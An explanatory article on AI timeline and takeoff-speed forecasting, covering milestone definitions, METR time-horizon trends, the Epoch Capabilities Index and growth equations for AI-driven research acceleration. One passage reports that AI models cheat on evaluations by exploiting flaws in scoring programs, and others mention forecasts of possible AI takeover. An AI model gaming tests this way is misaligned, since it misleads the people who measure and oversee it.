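# AI timelines and takeoff speed forecasts, and how time pressure shapes safety decisions

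## What are AI timelines and takeoff speeds, and what do they have to do with deadlines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching skilled people at most mental work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one advanced milestone to the next, such as from automating programming to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks). Academics, forecasting groups and AI companies publish such forecasts. These forecasts matter for safety because it takes time to test an AI system, secure it and learn to control it, and a developer who believes little time is left may do this work differently or skip some of it.

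The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards. You can know one without knowing the other. In a hypothetical example, AI could take over all programming in 2028 or in 2045, and in either case superintelligence could follow one year later or ten.

| | Fast takeoff (1 year) | Slow takeoff (10 years) |
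|---|---|---|
| **Early (programming automated in 2028)** | Superintelligence in 2029 | Superintelligence in 2038 |
| **Late (programming automated in 2045)** | Superintelligence in 2046 | Superintelligence in 2055 |

In the early and slow case, safety researchers get little warning but then have ten years to study very capable systems. In the late and fast case, they have many years to prepare but only one year to work on the systems that worry them.

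AI timelines and takeoff speeds are logically separate, but they may be correlated. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, found that shorter timelines tended to come with faster takeoffs in simulations for its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Self-improvement was at least as explosive as in the group's previous model in about 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which AI far outperformed human programmers as early as 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was not sure that the link is real. He suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast on a longer timeline because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

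OpenAI's leadership had based a strategy on a similar idea. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that of the four combinations of early or late arrival and slow or fast takeoff, many people there thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest, partly because there would be less spare computing power. If so, moving fast now could leave more time later, when it would be more useful. The simulations do not refute this argument, because their correlation comes from facts about the technology that developers don't choose, whereas Altman's argument was about what happens when developers choose to hurry.

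### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone but the least precisely defined. OpenAI describes it as AI "generally smarter than humans". The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones, each with a test that one could in principle run.

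| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power and no human programmers, coding goes as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The AI can do all the coding, and it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member matched the company's best researcher |
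| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks | The AI does those jobs at a level above the best person by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional |

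By definition, a SAR is also an AC, and a superintelligence is more capable than a TED-AI. The step from SAR to TED-AI is less strictly defined, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion of research skill into general skill very rough. AGI has no settled place in the sequence. A forecaster with a modest definition may put it near the AC, and one with a demanding definition may put it near the TED-AI. The definition also changes the apparent takeoff speed, because for the same date of superintelligence, a lower bar for AGI means an earlier AGI and a longer takeoff.

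Forecasters can therefore agree about what will happen and still publish different dates. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting the first AGI system, probably inside the company that built it, while the economist is forecasting a measurable change in society. Deployment comes between the two and can be slow. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lags may be a poor guide. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds other kinds of milestones, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the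 outcome.

The earliest of these dates usually matters most for a developer's safety work because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a dangerous capability can have consequences before anyone deploys it widely. The economist's 2045 date may be accurate and still leave the developer no extra time.

Some disagreement comes from wording alone. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do any job made up of tasks, so it is hard to see a real difference of 69 years between the two. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including deployment time, but the question was about when occupations could be automated, not when they would be. Even with the definition held constant, framing the question differently can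 move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates, and a few of those dates can summarize it. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The forecaster sees a 25% chance that it arrives before the 25% date, a 50% chance that it arrives between the 25% and 75% dates, and a 25% chance that it arrives after the 75% date or never.

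In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He has since moved to much earlier dates, but the shape of that forecast is typical. The median is five years after the 10% date, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after the median. Quoting only "2032" left out the 10% chance that the milestone would arrive within about eighteen months. Forecasts of takeoff speed also assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. Lifland put 30% on superintelligence arriving within a year of the Automated Coder, and 60% on it arriving within three.

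A developer who schedules essential safety work to finish at the median date accepts an even chance of finishing too late. Planning for the 10% date takes more resources and will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 timeline would allow, or if it relies entirely on 2027, with no fallback if progress takes longer.

Many forecasts are also conditional. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a condition can change the probability a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the SAR past that year. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, and the forecaster could honestly publish either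 figure. If a slowdown did happen and 2027 passed without a SAR, the conditional forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

### Where the idea of takeoff came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, made the founding argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. According to *I. J. Good*, an entry in the online collection SuperintelligenceRecord, he thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument about what would follow doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

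In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) treated timelines and takeoff speed separately. He wrote that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker, however long the wait. His 2014 book of the same name sorted takeoffs by duration into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. He reasoned that a system's rate of improvement equals the effort going into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the AI itself supplied most of that effort, a point he called crossover, each improvement would speed up the next, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

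The guide's writer was not persuaded, mainly because of the period before crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time, which is a very weak feedback loop. For the loop to be strong, an AI would have to contribute to nearly everything its developer does.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it tends to come first. A worse version of AGI would already have a very large effect, so the world would change a great deal before the most powerful systems existed. The natural objection is that chimpanzees are a slightly worse version of humans and have built nothing comparable to what humans have. Christiano answered that evolution never selected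 chimpanzees for making technology, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

He also made a testable prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it as the claim that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained, and a takeoff lasting a few years falls into Bostrom's moderate class. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. His gradualism was also compatible with short timelines. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

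### Time pressure and its sources

Time pressure is the perception that there is less time available than the work needs. Both amounts are estimates, so a team that expects its safety tests to take ten weeks and thinks it has six is under time pressure even if the release will be delayed for a reason it hasn't heard about. Slack is spare time in a schedule that can absorb delays or further checks. A team with twelve weeks for ten weeks of testing can investigate a strange result in week nine, but a team with no slack has to ask for a postponement or leave the result unexamined.

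An AI developer may feel that time is short because of a forecast, a release date or a rival's progress. These pressures often occur together, but they work in different ways.

Nobody chooses the date in a forecast, and it can change suddenly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who then expected faster progress than the rest of his group, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, new evidence had led the whole group to expect one in 2027. A developer who trusted these forecasts would have lost more than a year of the time it expected to have before a SAR arrived, even though its own schedule hadn't changed.

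A release date is much closer, often weeks away. Because the company chooses the date, it can also move it, though it would lose some revenue or reputation.

A developer cannot control a rival's progress and can see only part of it. Sarma and colleagues note that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each briefly took top positions on performance tests before the next overtook it. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. This timing suggests that the companies watch one another closely, but it does not show that any of them shortened its testing to keep up.

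The remedies differ as well. Postponing a launch gives people more time before that launch but doesn't change a timeline forecast. Pressure from rivals calls for some understanding between them. OpenAI's charter has a clause of this type, about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development.

### From forecast to safety

The worry that short timelines make AI less safe assumes that forecasts affect how much time developers think they have, that this affects their decisions, and that those decisions reduce safety. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

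A published forecast doesn't necessarily change how much time people think they have. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. There is better evidence that perceived time affects decisions. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. However, they were giving advice in a scenario, without the real pressure of shipping a product or facing a competitor.

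Short timelines affect safety decisions, but it is less certain whether they make developers more or less cautious. Lifland and colleagues treat a SAR in 2027 as a reason to pause or substantially slow frontier development. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Another developer could respond to the same facts by cutting its testing to stay ahead.

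The resulting decision may improve or reduce safety. Shortening a test period can leave a serious flaw undetected, or it can merely remove a check that never finds anything. A delay can give researchers time to fix a problem, but it can also let a less careful company take the lead. If a frontier developer slows down, the forecast that prompted the delay changes too, because the slowdown pushes back the date being forecast.

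## How are trends in AI performance turned into a date?

Many timeline forecasts begin with how fast a measure of AI performance has been rising. The forecaster decides what level would count as the milestone and calculates when the trend would reach it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

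### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They used tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than eight hours.

METR first times people on the tasks. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

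METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets the model run commands and use tools. The model attempts each task six times. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. One way to write the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a task of length h, the model's odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

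The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because β is small. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a β of about 0.58, which means that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only a third. Because success also rises slowly as tasks get shorter, a task has to be very short before the model is reliable.

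Length is also only one of the things that make a task hard. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work alone. METR finds that when a model succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person.

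METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### The record since 2019

In its March 2025 paper, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about one hour. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The long-run trend stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

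| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the difference between the last two columns came from the change in tasks. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The long-run figure matched partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

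METR published the latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the best models would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, but anyone who extrapolated the long-run trend in early 2025 probably underestimated progress.

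### From a trend to a date

To get a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues used a target of one working month, or 167 hours. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, which is about 9.5 months at the new rate and 18 months at the old one. The table starts from 20 November 2026 and adds two other targets. The last row assumes an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio in the 2025 paper.

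| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |

The data can help a forecaster choose the doubling time, but the target horizon is a judgement. The Automated Coder is defined by the point at which an AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and METR's results don't show what horizon that would require. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project, so a 167-hour horizon would not mean that the AI could do an experienced employee's month of work. One could also argue for a much longer target. Gary Marcus points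 out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

Estimating a date for AGI takes a further step. A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a 2025 forum discussion, added the time until AI could do month-long tasks to the time from there to AGI. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the first part was about two years. The commenter assumed two more years for the second part, without a measured trend to support that figure, and arrived at 2029. Going back to a seven-month doubling time would have added two years to the estimate.

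The doubling time may also keep shrinking. An AGI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at regular intervals would never produce. In a forum discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a co-author said the paper left out faster-than-exponential forecasts because they depend so heavily on prior assumptions, such as whether each doubling is 10% or 20% faster than the one before.

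That choice greatly affects the date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The intervals then add up to 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in November 2029. If each takes 20% less time, the total is 18 months and the date is May 2028. A few years of noisy data are not enough to determine which percentage is right, or whether the doubling time is shrinking at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI's help with research, which is some reason to expect a further speed-up.

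### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

The other main series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared, using a method like the one examiners use for students who sat different papers. For a mathematics index on a similar scale, Epoch modelled the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An AI whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

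Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 170 has no obvious meaning in terms of work, so a forecaster has to convert it into another measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in time horizon.

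In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Score at time t | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant, but different for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
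| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, more steeply for a larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

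Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in this test already means a constant doubling time.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best predictions overall came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and to other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on those conditions.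 Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't establish how fast progress will be in the future. If the change to reasoning models caused the acceleration, progress may continue at its new steady rate until something else changes, but if the true curve is hyperbolic, progress will keep getting faster. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

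Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. No measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so whether progress is "accelerating" depends on the measure. This is a strong objection to statements about capability in general, but it matters less for a forecast of when AI will do month-long software tasks. That forecast requires only that the measure rises predictably and that the target has a definite place on it.

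### Whether the tasks represent real work

Most criticism of the time horizon concerns the gap between METR's tasks and real work. A constant gap would only delay the forecast date. For example, if real work were always ten times harder than the tasks suggest, the target would be 3.3 doublings further away, or about a year at the current rate. A growing gap would be a bigger problem because the forecast would be using the wrong doubling rate.

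Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs and has found that AI does worse on messier ones. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. METR's main defence is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed widely.

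AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, success falls to that level only when the tasks are about a day long. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives several hours. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

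OpenAI's figures show faster progress on longer tasks. Its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At these low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones. A forecaster can then expect an earlier date for AI that only has to succeed sometimes, with a person or a test to catch its failures, than for AI that has to work unsupervised.

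### Weak points in the measurements

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The doubling time could then be wrong too.

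Long tasks are scarce, largely because of cost. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would cost more than $1 million. With so few tasks, a few successes can change the result a lot. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current rate.

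By then the best models could do almost everything in the collection, a problem known as saturation. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged version was nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In response, it added the longer tasks used for the November figures. Marcus replied to the excitement in May that the old tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. But very high success rates are hard to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

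Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the score. It also rewrote or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating it misses makes the estimated horizon too long, and the effect is probably greatest for the newest models, whose scores depend on a few long tasks.

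None of these repairs helps with work that no program can score. AI companies train their models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Ratings like these don't yield a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

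## How do takeoff models calculate the effect of AI doing AI research?

Takeoff models start from the inputs to AI research, mainly researchers and computing power, and calculate how the pace of progress changes as AI does more of the work. Forecasters who extend a performance trend assume that its causes will carry on as before. That assumption fails if AI takes over much of the research, because AI progress would then speed up further AI progress. Two METR researchers who wrote a paper on takeoff models with seven other economists say in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect the rapid growth in AI capabilities of the past five years to accelerate.

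Most of these models concern a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone, without more chips, makes AI progress accelerate rapidly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to make.

### The growth equation

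The usual starting point is an equation that economists use for technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to more labour. Doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about half if λ = 0.6, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve.

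Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per month or year:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the research staff stays the same size, E is constant while A rises, so the growth rate falls. Companies can keep the growth rate up by hiring more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the simplest assumption is that E rises in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate becomes:

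growth rate = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

The table works through two examples in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
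| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |

Each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before if β is 0.4, and 15% more if β is 0.8. AI labour still helps a great deal in the second case, because with a human staff of constant size each doubling would take 74% more time than the last.

The middle column reaches infinity after about 93 months, as a time horizon does in a limited time if its doublings keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware can only run so fast, and the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have also checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics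 of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. He argues that the equation can still describe the period before it fails well, just as exponential growth describes a population that has not yet run short of food.

### Estimates of the ratio

Economists can estimate λ/β from history without knowing λ and β separately. If software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, then E^λ and A^β must have risen at the same pace, which means that:

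λ/β = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

The ratio is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. If the number of researchers doubled every two years and software quality doubled every year, the ratio would be 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one for Forethought, a research organisation that has done much of the work on software intelligence explosions, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another there. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced estimates for Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. These researchers mostly measured software quality by efficiency. By this measure, software doubles in quality when an AI needs half as much computation to reach the same performance.

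| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which suggests acceleration, but three of the five ranges extend well below 1, so deceleration remains possible.

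Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over three fields of AI research, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. A recent estimate is that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling took that long, progress would be ten times faster than today about 17 months after full automation. By then, eight or nine doublings would have made the software more than 300 times better.

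A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Tadepalli and Ord both take λ to be at most 1. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.43, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months instead of 17.

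### Models of partial automation

The calculation so far begins with AI doing all the research, but AI is taking over the work gradually. Davidson modelled this transition in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them.

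In Davidson's model, each newly automated task adds to the research input. A version of the growth equation calculates how much this input improves software. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. The larger the gap between 20% and 100% automation, the slower the takeoff. Computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson expected. Forecasters can also now use measurements of what AI does instead of comparisons with the brain. Most later models keep his division of research into tasks.

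The AI Futures Project's model has three stages. The first, which ends when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, extends METR's time-horizon trend to a target horizon. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last.

The second stage, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, adds research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them. After that, progress depends more on choosing better experiments. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

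In the third stage, AI has replaced the human researchers and keeps improving its own taste, while ideas keep getting harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding and no extra chips. This is the λ/β condition again, with better judgement in place of the larger workforce in Forethought's calculation. In some simulations, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and reaching superintelligence requires more computing power. Kokotajlo has said he trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

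The model has 33 parameters, and its results can be very sensitive to them. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, found that the setting for how much easier each doubling of the horizon becomes could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he replaced the model with one that has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its main equation is:

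dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing power. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. Each remaining task therefore has twice as many people available when AI can do half of the tasks, and a hundred times as many when it can do 99%.

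A second equation makes f follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% would require between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take between seven and 20 months.

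In Kwa's median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research in late 2032. The date depends mainly on β and on how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and does not put much weight on the exact date. He could not test the model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. His work does show that a simple model can forecast very rapid progress in the early 2030s without assuming full automation or AI with superhuman taste, though the forecast requires continued growth in computing power.

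### Weak links

Economists have long objected to models in which machines take over most of a job. When a process needs many steps, the slowest ones limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI writes code a thousand times faster but people still have to approve each experiment, approval soon takes up most of the time.

The effect of automating only some research tasks depends on whether extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks almost instantly and people concentrate on the other 10%. If no task can make up for another, as Kwa assumes, research can become at most ten times as productive. Tadepalli's central assumption allows some substitution, which raises the limit to about 370 times. In both cases, the limit rises only when AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

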